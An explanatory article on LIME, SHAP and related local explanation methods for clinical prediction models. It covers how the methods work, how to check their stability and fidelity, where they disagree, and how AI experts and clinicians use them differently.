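# Explaining individual predictions to AI experts and to clinicians: LIME and other local explanations in medicine

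## Two readers of a local explanation and the decisions they face

A local explanation describes which inputs drove a model's prediction for one case. In medicine, the case is usually a patient and the prediction is a probability, such as the chance that a tumour is malignant. The explanation is often a short list of facts about the patient, each with a number showing how much it raised or lowered the probability. AI experts, the people who build, test and maintain models, read these lists to judge whether a model is fit for use. Clinicians, the doctors and nurses who treat patients, see the lists on a screen next to a prediction about someone in their care. The best-known method for producing local explanations is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which three computer scientists at the University of Washington introduced in 2016. People disagree about whether explanations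 that are useful to AI experts can also be useful to clinicians.

### What the models take in and put out

A clinical prediction model takes in facts about a patient, called features, and returns a probability. Features can include age, blood pressure, a laboratory value or the pixels of a scan. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that a patient has a condition now, while a prognostic model estimates the chance of a later event. QRISK3, for example, estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. According to *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024), the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment once that risk reaches 10%. Software that gives a clinician such a prediction or recommendation is called a clinical decision support system.

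Some models are simple enough to read. A small logistic regression has one weight per feature, so anyone with the weights can work out why one patient scored higher than another. But a random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, and a deep neural network may have millions of parameters. Researchers call these models black boxes because nobody can follow how they turn inputs into an output, even when every parameter is visible.

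This opacity causes practical problems. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease. They also describe a risk model in which asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of complications because asthma patients in the data had received aggressive care, which the model did not account for.

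### How good a model is, over many patients

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the usual performance measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classed 414 of these women as high risk and missed 20. Its sensitivity, the proportion of people with the condition whom a model classes as high risk, was therefore 95%. Its specificity, the proportion of people without the condition whom a model classes as low risk, was 64% (296 of 460).

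Both figures change with the threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. It did less well on calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, because the women had 23% more cancers than it predicted. A good AUC does not guarantee good calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

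These measures describe a model's behaviour over a population. A doctor cannot use them to determine whether the warning for one patient is among the 164 false alarms.

### Global and local explanations

A global explanation describes which inputs matter to a model across many cases, often by ranking features by importance. It can differ sharply from a local explanation, because one patient's prediction may hardly depend on a highly ranked feature and may be determined by one that rarely matters.

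LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near that case. The main alternative, SHAP, starts from a baseline, usually the average prediction, and divides the gap between that baseline and the patient's prediction among the features. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Padmanabhan and colleagues give an example in which the average risk is 10%, a patient's risk is 15%, and SHAP splits the five-point gap into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications. The number a method assigns to a feature is called that feature's attribution.

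SHAP and LIME can give quite different attributions for the same prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied both to one patient whom a random forest had placed at low risk of heart disease. SHAP assigned the largest downward contribution, −0.15, to the type of chest pain. LIME assigned chest pain only −0.02 and gave −0.13 to the absence of angina during exercise. Both results can be correct because the methods define a feature's contribution differently. An AI expert can be expected to know this, but a clinician who sees only one of the two charts has no indication that the other exists.

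A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have to differ for the prediction to change, for example, "With a lower creatinine value, this patient's risk score would have stayed below the alarm threshold." Such a statement is dangerous because it sounds like advice on treatment. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, studied a system for predicting delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. They warned that clinicians might mistake a fall in the predicted risk for a fall in the actual risk, although the model had learned only correlations. The same caution applies to LIME and SHAP, whose attributions describe the model and not the causes of disease.

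### The decision about a model

An AI expert has to decide whether to deploy, change or withdraw a model. To do this, the expert tests the model on many cases, a process called technical validation. The tests can use thousands of past patients whose outcomes are already recorded, and no patient is waiting for the result.

Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At a large academic centre, it had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an article of August 2026. Models can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE, a 1999 model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, consistently overestimated mortality in data from 2001 to 2011. Efthimiou and colleagues cite it as a case for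 updating a model, for instance by adjusting its probabilities to fit current patients.

A hospital may withdraw a model suddenly. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later found that the share of patients with an alert on a given day had risen from 9% to 21% across four health systems. They did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and a sicker mix of patients could account for the higher share. The episode still complicates a neat division of labour between AI experts and clinicians, because nurses supplied the first evidence for a decision about the model.

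Developers also do not always use the time and cases available to them. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models already in clinical use. Only 27% had been validated on outside data, and developers had updated only 13% after installation.

### The decision about a patient

A clinician has to decide quickly what to do for one patient. A senior doctor in the Zurich intensive care unit where Bienefeld and colleagues worked wanted to see "within minutes" whether a high risk score made sense and called for an emergency scan. The clinician also has evidence that the software lacks, because it "cannot see, hear, or touch the patient", as a doctor there put it.

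*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that extra evidence improves doctors' decisions, using data on 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score for such patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine characteristics such as pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine and then, on paper, swapped the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair. If the doctors had no useful information beyond the nine characteristics, a swap should improve the decisions about as often as it worsens them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse and 2 would have made them better, so the doctors did have further information. It may have included whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

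Yet the doctors were no more accurate than the score. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors' decisions, with almost the same sensitivity (98% for the score and 99% for the doctors). A clinician can therefore know a fact that should override the model and still do worse than the model on average. The features missing from an explanation may be the useful part, because a doctor who sees that blood thinners did not affect the score has a reason to adjust it.

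Models can also be given more of what clinicians know. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, trained a model on pager messages between staff at one US hospital, from a collection of 1.5 million. Such messages can mention a nurse's worry before anyone enters it in the patient's record. The messages alone gave an AUC of 0.724 for predicting deterioration within 12 hours, below the 0.773 of the Epic Deterioration Index, the warning score the hospital already used. A model that combined the two reached 0.797.

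### Two kinds of trust in the LIME paper

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, already distinguishes between these decisions. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it, while trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once in use. The paper's opening example, a diagram, concerns the first kind of trust. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor then uses medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it clear that an intelligible explanation leaves a doctor "much better positioned" to decide, but they did not test this on doctors.

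*Why Should I Trust You?* states that interpretability "depends on the target audience". Machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on one another, while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. The paper also states that one explanation is not enough to establish trust in a whole model, and it proposes explaining a varied selection of cases.

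This only partly supports the idea of separate explanations for different readers. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the form of an explanation depends on its audience, but they use the same kind of explanation for both kinds of trust, showing one to help a reader trust a prediction and a batch to help a reader trust a model. In one of their experiments, people who were not machine learning experts compared models using such batches.

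### The claim that one explanation cannot serve both

Later papers say more firmly that explanations must suit their audience. *From Explainability to Action* (2025), on mental health screening, says that a "one-size-fits-all" explanation "will fail", and that a concise dashboard or a single paragraph often works better for clinicians than a detailed chart of feature importance. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, a review from February 2026, describes many current methods as tools for developers that have not been adapted for clinicians. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* reaches a similar verdict, but its list of what doctors need includes the origin of the data, the risk of bias, and the model's performance and uncertainties. Most of these are facts about the model as a whole, so a plainer local explanation would not supply them.

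The rule exists because the two readers judge explanations by different standards. An AI expert needs fidelity, a close match between the explanation and what the model does, because an explanation that hides a fault can't help find it. Bienefeld and colleagues found that clinicians look for clinical plausibility, meaning that a prediction and its stated reasons fit medical knowledge and the patient at hand. The asthma model shows how these standards can conflict. A faithful explanation would list asthma as a reason for low risk. An AI expert would recognize this as a fault and could start to repair it, but a clinician with minutes to act would have to guess whether the rest of the prediction is sound despite the strange reason.

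Profession may be the wrong way to sort readers, however. The framework in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) describes people by their knowledge, the context of that knowledge and their goals. A physician who sits on a hospital's AI committee would then need one explanation in the meeting and perhaps another on the ward. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) adds that treating "the clinician" as a single type hides differences among clinicians, and that focusing on clinicians can exclude patients. Nurses, patients and regulators are also readers, with their own needs. Often nobody has decided who the reader is. For 17 of the 56 models in the review by Saelmans and colleagues, the publications named no intended user.

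The claim can be tested. The most direct evidence against it would be a single display that helped AI experts spot a faulty model and also helped clinicians towards appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The claim would also be weaker if clinicians decided no better with a display of their own than with the experts' chart, or if clinicians differed more from one another than from AI experts. Stated preferences are weaker evidence than decisions, because a doctor may decide well with a chart they dislike, or like a chart that leads them into over-reliance, which means following advice that is wrong. If no explanation improved clinicians' decisions, designing separate ones would not help, and a hospital might do better to show the prediction alone.

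## How to produce a LIME explanation and check it

LIME uses only a model's predictions. The software sends the model many altered copies of one case, records the predictions and fits a simple linear model to them. It therefore works for a random forest, a neural network or a commercial product whose code is secret. An AI expert has to choose, among other things, how to alter the case and which copies to count most. Each choice can change the explanation, so the expert has to check the effects before anyone relies on the result.

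### The procedure

1. Describe the case as a list of facts that are each on or off. This list is the interpretable representation. For a clinical note, each fact can be the presence of one word, even if the model itself works with strings of numbers that nobody can read.
2. Make perturbed samples, which are copies of the case with some facts switched off at random.
3. Convert each sample into the form that the model accepts, and record the model's prediction for it.
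4. Give each sample a proximity weight, which is larger the more the sample resembles the original case.
5. Choose at most K features for the explanation, so that a person can take it in.
6. Fit a linear model to the recorded predictions, using only the K features and counting the heavily weighted samples most. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the whole procedure is one minimisation problem:

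$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[\, L(g) + C(g) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the case and $f$ is the complex model, so $f(x)$ is the predicted probability. $G$ is a set of models simple enough to read, here linear models, and $g$ is any one of them. The loss $L(g)$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$. The complexity penalty $C(g)$ is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ features and infinite otherwise. The explanation $g^{*}$ is the $g$ with the smallest $L(g) + C(g)$.

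The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$L(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \big(f(z_i) - g(b_i)\big)^2$$

$N$ is the number of perturbed samples, and $i$ numbers them. Each sample has two forms: $b_i$ is a list of ones and zeros for the facts that are on and off, and $z_i$ is the same sample in the model's own input format. The difference $f(z_i) - g(b_i)$ is the linear model's error on that sample. The proximity weight $w_i$ defines what counts as near and comes from an exponential kernel:

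$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$d_i$ is the distance between the case and the sample. A sample identical to the case has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$ and 0.02 at twice that distance.

Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues chose K features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of less useful features to zero, and then fitted the chosen features by ordinary least squares. According to the official LIME documentation, the current software instead adds features one at a time if K is 6 or less, and for a larger K it keeps those with the highest weights in a fit on all the features. Its final fit is a ridge regression, which pulls every coefficient slightly towards zero.

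### From words to patient records

The 2016 paper deals with text and images, where switching a feature off means deleting a word or greying out a patch. Deleting a patient's age doesn't work for most models, because they need a value for every feature. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the software handles tables. It divides each numeric feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training patients. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each numeric feature, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The feature is on if this value falls in the same bin as the patient's, and off otherwise. For categories such as sex, the software draws values in proportion to their frequency in the training data.

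Tabular LIME needs training data, or at least summary statistics, while text LIME needs only the text. By default, tabular LIME samples from the whole range of the training data, not only from values close to the patient's. Text LIME uses cosine distance, which compares the mix of words, and tabular LIME uses straight-line distance. Both take 5,000 samples by default.

Binning makes the chart easier to read, because a line can refer to "creatinine above 1.3" instead of an exact value, but it discards information. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that any two patients who share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the top quarter of ages runs from 75 to 98, a 76-year-old and a 97-year-old with similar test results get the same list of reasons even if the model predicts very different risks for them, while a 74-year-old may get quite a different list.

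The number of bins matters too. When LIME explains a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the model's own, and features that the model ignores get zero. But Garreau and von Luxburg could make these coefficients almost vanish by using five bins instead of four. In the case they explained, every value was near the middle of its range. With five bins, the average of the middle bin was about equal to the average of the others, so LIME's coefficients were close to zero for all ten features, although the model used them.

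### An invented heart-attack patient

Suppose a model starts from a heart-attack risk of 0.05. It adds 0.50 for past angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries), 0.10 for age over 75 and 0.10 for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It adds a further 0.20 if the patient is over 75 and has atrial fibrillation. A patient with all three has a risk of 0.95.

Three on/off features allow only eight combinations, so LIME can use all of them instead of sampling at random. In this example, each feature switched off multiplies a sample's weight by 0.25.

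| Past angina | Over 75 | Atrial fibrillation | Model's risk | Weight | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.95 | 1 | 0.942 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.682 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.682 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.442 |
| yes | no | no | 0.55 | 0.0625 | 0.422 |
| no | yes | no | 0.15 | 0.0625 | 0.182 |
| no | no | yes | 0.15 | 0.0625 | 0.182 |
| no | no | no | 0.05 | 0.0156 | −0.078 |

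The weighted fit gives 0.50 for angina, 0.26 for age over 75 and 0.26 for atrial fibrillation, with a starting value of −0.078. These add up to 0.942 for the patient, close to the model's 0.95. The fit is much worse for people unlike the patient. For someone with none of the three features, it gives an impossible probability of −0.078.

The age coefficient is 0.26 because the linear model has no term for the combination of age and atrial fibrillation, so the extra 0.20 from that combination goes into their separate coefficients. Samples with atrial fibrillation carry 80% of the total weight, so the age coefficient includes 80% of the 0.20, or 0.16, on top of its own 0.10. The atrial fibrillation coefficient is 0.26 by the same calculation. If all eight samples had equal weight, the share would be 50% and both coefficients would be 0.20. With a very narrow kernel, almost all the weight goes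 to the patient's own combination, and both coefficients approach 0.30.

SHAP gives a different answer. It divides the 0.90 gap between the prediction for this patient and the prediction for a baseline patient with none of the three features, averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be added. Atrial fibrillation adds 0.10 if it comes before age and 0.30 if it comes after, so it gets 0.20. Age also gets 0.20 and angina gets 0.50, so the three contributions add up to 0.90.

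So atrial fibrillation's contribution can correctly be given as 0.20, 0.26 or 0.30. Without atrial fibrillation, this patient's predicted risk would fall by 0.30, from 0.95 to 0.65. A doctor who read the 0.20 on a SHAP chart as the size of that fall would be wrong about the model.

### Repeated runs

Twenty on/off features have more than a million combinations, so in practice LIME uses a random sample of them, and a second run can give different feature weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among several sources of uncertainty in LIME, and Gruber warns in *LIME and Sampling* that feature weights can differ strongly between runs. The review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* reports that LIME's feature rankings varied more than SHAP's when researchers repeated both methods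 on the same inputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* concludes that this instability limits LIME's use in high-stakes decision support, where reproducibility is a regulatory requirement.

An expert can check an explanation's stability by running LIME many times on the same patient and looking at the spread of each coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg usually did 100 runs. They proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, so an expert can reduce the instability caused by random sampling by drawing more samples. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop, so 100 runs would take under five minutes. Fixing the random seed, so that every run uses the same samples, makes the output reproducible but no less arbitrary. If the leading feature or the sign of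 an important coefficient changes from run to run, the explanation is not ready to use.

More samples do not help if the explanation is sensitive to the patient's own data. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a drop of up to 53% in the stability of explanations when 10% noise was added to medical images. Such small changes can alter an explanation without changing the prediction. An expert can test for this by changing each value within its measurement error and explaining the case again. SHAP needs the same test. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that its explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary.

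### Local fit and kernel width

The LIME software returns two numbers that help the expert check fidelity. One is the linear model's prediction for the patient, to compare with the complex model's prediction (0.942 against 0.95 in the example). The other is R², the share of the variation in the complex model's predictions, across the weighted samples, that the linear model reproduces (0.98 in the example). If the complex model's behaviour near the patient is far from linear, R² will be low and no list of linear coefficients can be faithful.

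Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME's fidelity on interpretable models. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, and limited each model to ten words for any one review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the models had used. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features in sparse models, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a clinical model that combines dozens of correlated measurements, where the right features aren't known in advance.

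A high R² does not show that the kernel width is right. With equal weights, the R² of the fit for the invented patient barely drops, to 0.97, but two of the three attributions fall from 0.26 to 0.20. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper considers the choice of neighbourhood especially critical for tabular data.

The default kernel for tabular data is wide. The software sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and its kernel has $2\sigma^2$ where the original formula has $\sigma^2$. A sample that differs from the patient in every feature therefore still has 41% of the weight of one that matches in every feature, so the explanation is only loosely local. For the invented patient, the default width would give about 0.21 each for age and atrial fibrillation, almost the same as weighting all samples equally.

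Changing the kernel width can reverse an explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for a model trained on wine data and found that one feature's coefficient changed sign. They recommend large widths, which give steadier results but make the explanation less specific to the patient. With a very narrow kernel, most samples have almost no weight, so the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. (The 0.30 in the example appears only because that fit has no penalty.) Since no width is correct for every purpose, an expert should repeat the explanation at several widths and keep only the conclusions that hold at all of them.

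### Impossible patients and correlated features

Tabular LIME draws each feature independently, so it ignores how features correlate in real patients. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, both reflect the amount of red blood cells and nearly always rise and fall together, but LIME will still create patients with very high haemoglobin and very low haematocrit. The model's training data contained no such patients, so its predictions for them may be meaningless, yet LIME uses those predictions in the fit like any others.

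An expert can check for this problem by measuring how far the perturbed samples lie from the nearest real patients. If many are far away, the expert can instead fit the linear model to real patients who resemble the case. This works only if the dataset contains enough similar patients, which is least likely when the patient is unusual.

Correlation also makes the division of credit unreliable. A model can get the same information from haemoglobin or from haematocrit, and which one it relies on may depend on chance during training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this problem has no full solution, in a proof checked with the software Lean. If one accurate model relies mainly on haemoglobin and an equally accurate one relies mainly on haematocrit, a faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, so it cannot be stable across the two. Only declaring a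 tie avoids this conflict, and a ranking with a tie is incomplete.

The theorem means that a hospital could retrain a model, keep the same accuracy and find that the reasons for a patient's score have changed. It does not prevent an expert from getting a stable explanation of one fixed model. Experts can avoid a false choice between strongly correlated features by grouping them, so that LIME switches them on and off together.

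### Disagreement between methods

SHAP and LIME gave very different attributions to chest pain for the heart-disease patient described by Padmanabhan and colleagues. AI experts regularly encounter such disagreements. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used local explanations at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All 25 worked for US technology or financial companies, so the figures may not hold for medicine.

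The data scientists said that two methods disagreed when they had different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They did not expect the numbers to match, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares are different quantities. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria for disagreement into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. Another, rank correlation, is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

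They then compared six methods on four datasets, and the amount of disagreement depended heavily on the data and the model. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, which have many more features. On photographs, however, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top image regions.

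Clinical comparisons vary just as widely. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, trained five models on 615 patient records to distinguish healthy donors from people with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. Across the 20 combinations of model and class, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features. The records had only 12 features, so two random lists of five would share about two on average, which is more than SHAP and LIME shared at the low end. Alalawi also cites a 2025 study of UK lung-cancer records by Rai and colleagues, in which both methods became less consistent as the outcomes became more imbalanced, as they are in many clinical datasets.

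*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports even less agreement. In 353,680 records, the highest rank correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11. Some of the disagreement is expected because permutation importance is a global measure of how much shuffling one feature across all patients reduces a model's accuracy. By contrast, *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found that SHAP and LIME had the same top three features: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age.

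LIME and SHAP can also disagree when the model is simple. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* compared LIME's local explanations with SHAP's overall ranking on recordings of eye movements. The rank correlation was 0.83 for a random forest but only 0.24 for a single decision tree, although the tree is easier to read.

When explanation methods conflict, AI experts have no agreed way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used such methods. The most common reasons for preferring one explanation were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with the person's intuition (32%). Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and only two suggested measuring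 fidelity. Many of the experts chose the explanation that seemed plausible to them, which weakens the contrast between experts who judge explanations by fidelity and clinicians who judge them by plausibility.

It is better to decide what question the explanation should answer before choosing a method. SHAP suits questions about why a patient's prediction differs from the average prediction, while removing a feature and querying the model again suits questions about that feature's effect on the prediction. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. That could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model, so the other checks are still needed.

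### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods cannot reliably show what the model would predict if a feature were a little higher or lower, which many users want to know. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

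Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's predicted risk rises or falls with creatinine. Tossing a coin gives the right answer half the time in either case, and always answering "rises" is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the sensitivity and specificity of such guesses add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no rule based only on the attributions can guarantee a higher total if the model could be any member of a flexible class, such as moderately large neural networks.

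The proof relies on SHAP's baseline, the other people with whom it compares the patient. They may be very different from the patient, so SHAP's attributions depend on how the model behaves far from the patient. Bilodeau and colleagues leave a model unchanged near the patient and alter it further away to give creatinine any attribution they choose. Two models can therefore have the same SHAP value for creatinine even if, near the patient, the predicted risk rises with creatinine in one and falls in the other.

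This result describes the worst case, and a particular hospital's model may pose less of a problem. But experiments in the same paper suggest that the problem is not limited to contrived models. The researchers trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, none of which consisted of patient records, and used attributions to infer how the networks responded to small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test.

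SHAP's values still correctly divide the gap between a prediction and its baseline, and all the methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not a complete method. In the experiments, LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, though not on images. However, the experiments tested a version of LIME that drew samples close to the case and used no bins. The default tabular version draws samples from across the training data, so the result may not carry over.

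Users can also query the model directly. For the invented patient, a single query with atrial fibrillation removed gives the correct drop of 0.30. Harder questions need more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 would be enough to detect whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. A computer can run that many queries during technical validation.

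### What clinicians should not have to interpret

A clinician should never have to interpret the kernel width, the number of samples, the spread between runs, the R² of the linear fit or a conflict between SHAP and LIME. These describe the explanation method, not the patient, and a doctor with only minutes to act cannot improve them.

Showing a clinician both charts when they conflict leaves the choice to someone with even less chance of resolving it. The data scientists in the study by Krishna and colleagues had no sound way to choose between conflicting explanations, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* concludes that clinicians don't either. One argument for showing more is that hiding a known conflict makes an explanation look more certain than it is. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggested showing users an estimate of an explanation's faithfulness, and according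 to the diabetes comparison, a single method gives clinicians a partial and possibly misleading picture. Interviews can help to establish how clinicians react to conflicting explanations.

The AI team can instead set pass marks for each check before the system goes live and withhold any explanation that does not meet them. The clinician would then see the prediction with a note that no reliable explanation is available. The team would also have to track how often this happens, because patients with unusual combinations of features, for whom LIME has the fewest realistic samples, may be the ones whose doctors most want an explanation.

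Keeping the check results from clinicians divides the labour but does not by itself require two kinds of explanation. Once an explanation has passed the checks, the AI expert and the clinician could both read the same list of features and attributions.

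## How AI experts use explanations to judge a model

In technical validation, AI experts first measure how well a model predicts, because they can reject without an explanation any model that predicts badly. They then use explanations to check whether a model that scores well does so for the wrong reasons.

### Performance comes first

Developers hold back some patients during training and test the finished model on them. For *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained models on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested them on 4,352 others. This is an easy test when the held-out patients come from the same places and years as the training patients, because the two groups are similar. Testing on later patients is harder. In the same paper, a model of hospital readmissions was trained on patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on patients from 2013. External validation,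 which uses patients from other hospitals, is harder still.

The expert next checks calibration, then repeats the tests within subgroups, such as women or patients over 80, because opposite errors can cancel out in the overall results. For example, if a model gives a risk of 20% to everyone in two equally large groups whose true rates are 10% and 30%, it is perfectly calibrated overall but overestimates the risk by 10 percentage points in the first group and underestimates it by 10 points in the second. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a 2018 article on an algorithm that was trained mostly on data from Western populations and could perform poorly in underrepresented groups.

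A model can test well by using a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the outcome in the available data but has no real connection to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so accuracy stays high. *Why Should I Trust You?* mentions a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that relied on the ID number would still be accurate on that dataset, but the ID number would appear in its explanations.

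### How to read the group-level displays

A logistic regression is usually shown as a table of odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2 for diabetes means that diabetes doubles the odds if all other features stay the same. This raises a risk of 10% to 18% and a risk of 50% to 67%, so doubling the odds does not double the risk. The size of an odds ratio also depends on the feature's unit. An odds ratio of 1.05 per year of age looks small beside the 2 for diabetes, but over 20 years it multiplies the odds by 2.65.

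Permutation importance works for any model and measures how much performance drops when an expert shuffles one feature's values across all patients. If shuffling age lowers the AUC from 0.85 to 0.80, the importance of age is 0.05. On a bar chart of these importances, a long bar means that the model relies on the feature, but it doesn't show whether high values raise or lower the risk. Correlated features can have misleadingly short bars. For example, the model can still rely on haematocrit when haemoglobin is shuffled, and vice versa, so both may look unimportant.

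Elshawi, Al-Mallah and Sakr (2019), in *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension*, applied several such displays to a random forest that predicted hypertension in 23,095 patients who had taken treadmill tests. They list as unsettled whether to shuffle the training data or the test data when calculating permutation importance. Test data suit validation better, because a feature that only helped the model memorise its training patients can look important on the training data.

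A SHAP summary plot, or beeswarm plot, has a row for each feature and a dot for each patient. A dot to the right of zero means the feature raised that patient's predicted risk, and the dot's distance from zero is the size of the attribution. The colour shows the patient's value for the feature. In the version that Padmanabhan and colleagues use, purple is low and yellow is high, so yellow dots on the right and purple dots on the left mean the predicted risk rises with the feature's value. A simpler version replaces the dots with one bar per feature, whose length is the mean absolute attribution.

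Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend using a partial dependence plot instead to see how the predicted risk changes as a feature rises. The expert sets the feature to the same value for every patient, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values, then plots the averages as a single line. Like tabular LIME, the method can create impossible patients when features are correlated.

Different displays can agree even when the model predicts poorly. Padmanabhan and colleagues give a heart-disease example in which a random forest and a logistic regression both relied heavily on chest pain and on the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram. They point out that this agreement is not evidence that either model will predict well for new patients.

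### What averages hide

Suppose a feature adds 0.20 to the predicted risk for half the patients and subtracts 0.20 for the rest. Its mean signed attribution is zero, so an expert who looks only at that figure will think the model ignores the feature. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.20, from which the expert can tell that the feature is important, but not that it raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others. A SHAP summary plot would show these two groups as separate clusters of dots.

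Caruana and colleagues found an interaction between age and cancer in their pneumonia data. For patients without cancer, the predicted risk of death rose with age, but the combination of age and cancer added the most risk for the youngest patients, perhaps because their cancers dated from childhood. A partial dependence plot for age merges these two patterns. An individual conditional expectation plot shows them separately by drawing one line per patient, but it becomes too crowded to read with thousands of patients.

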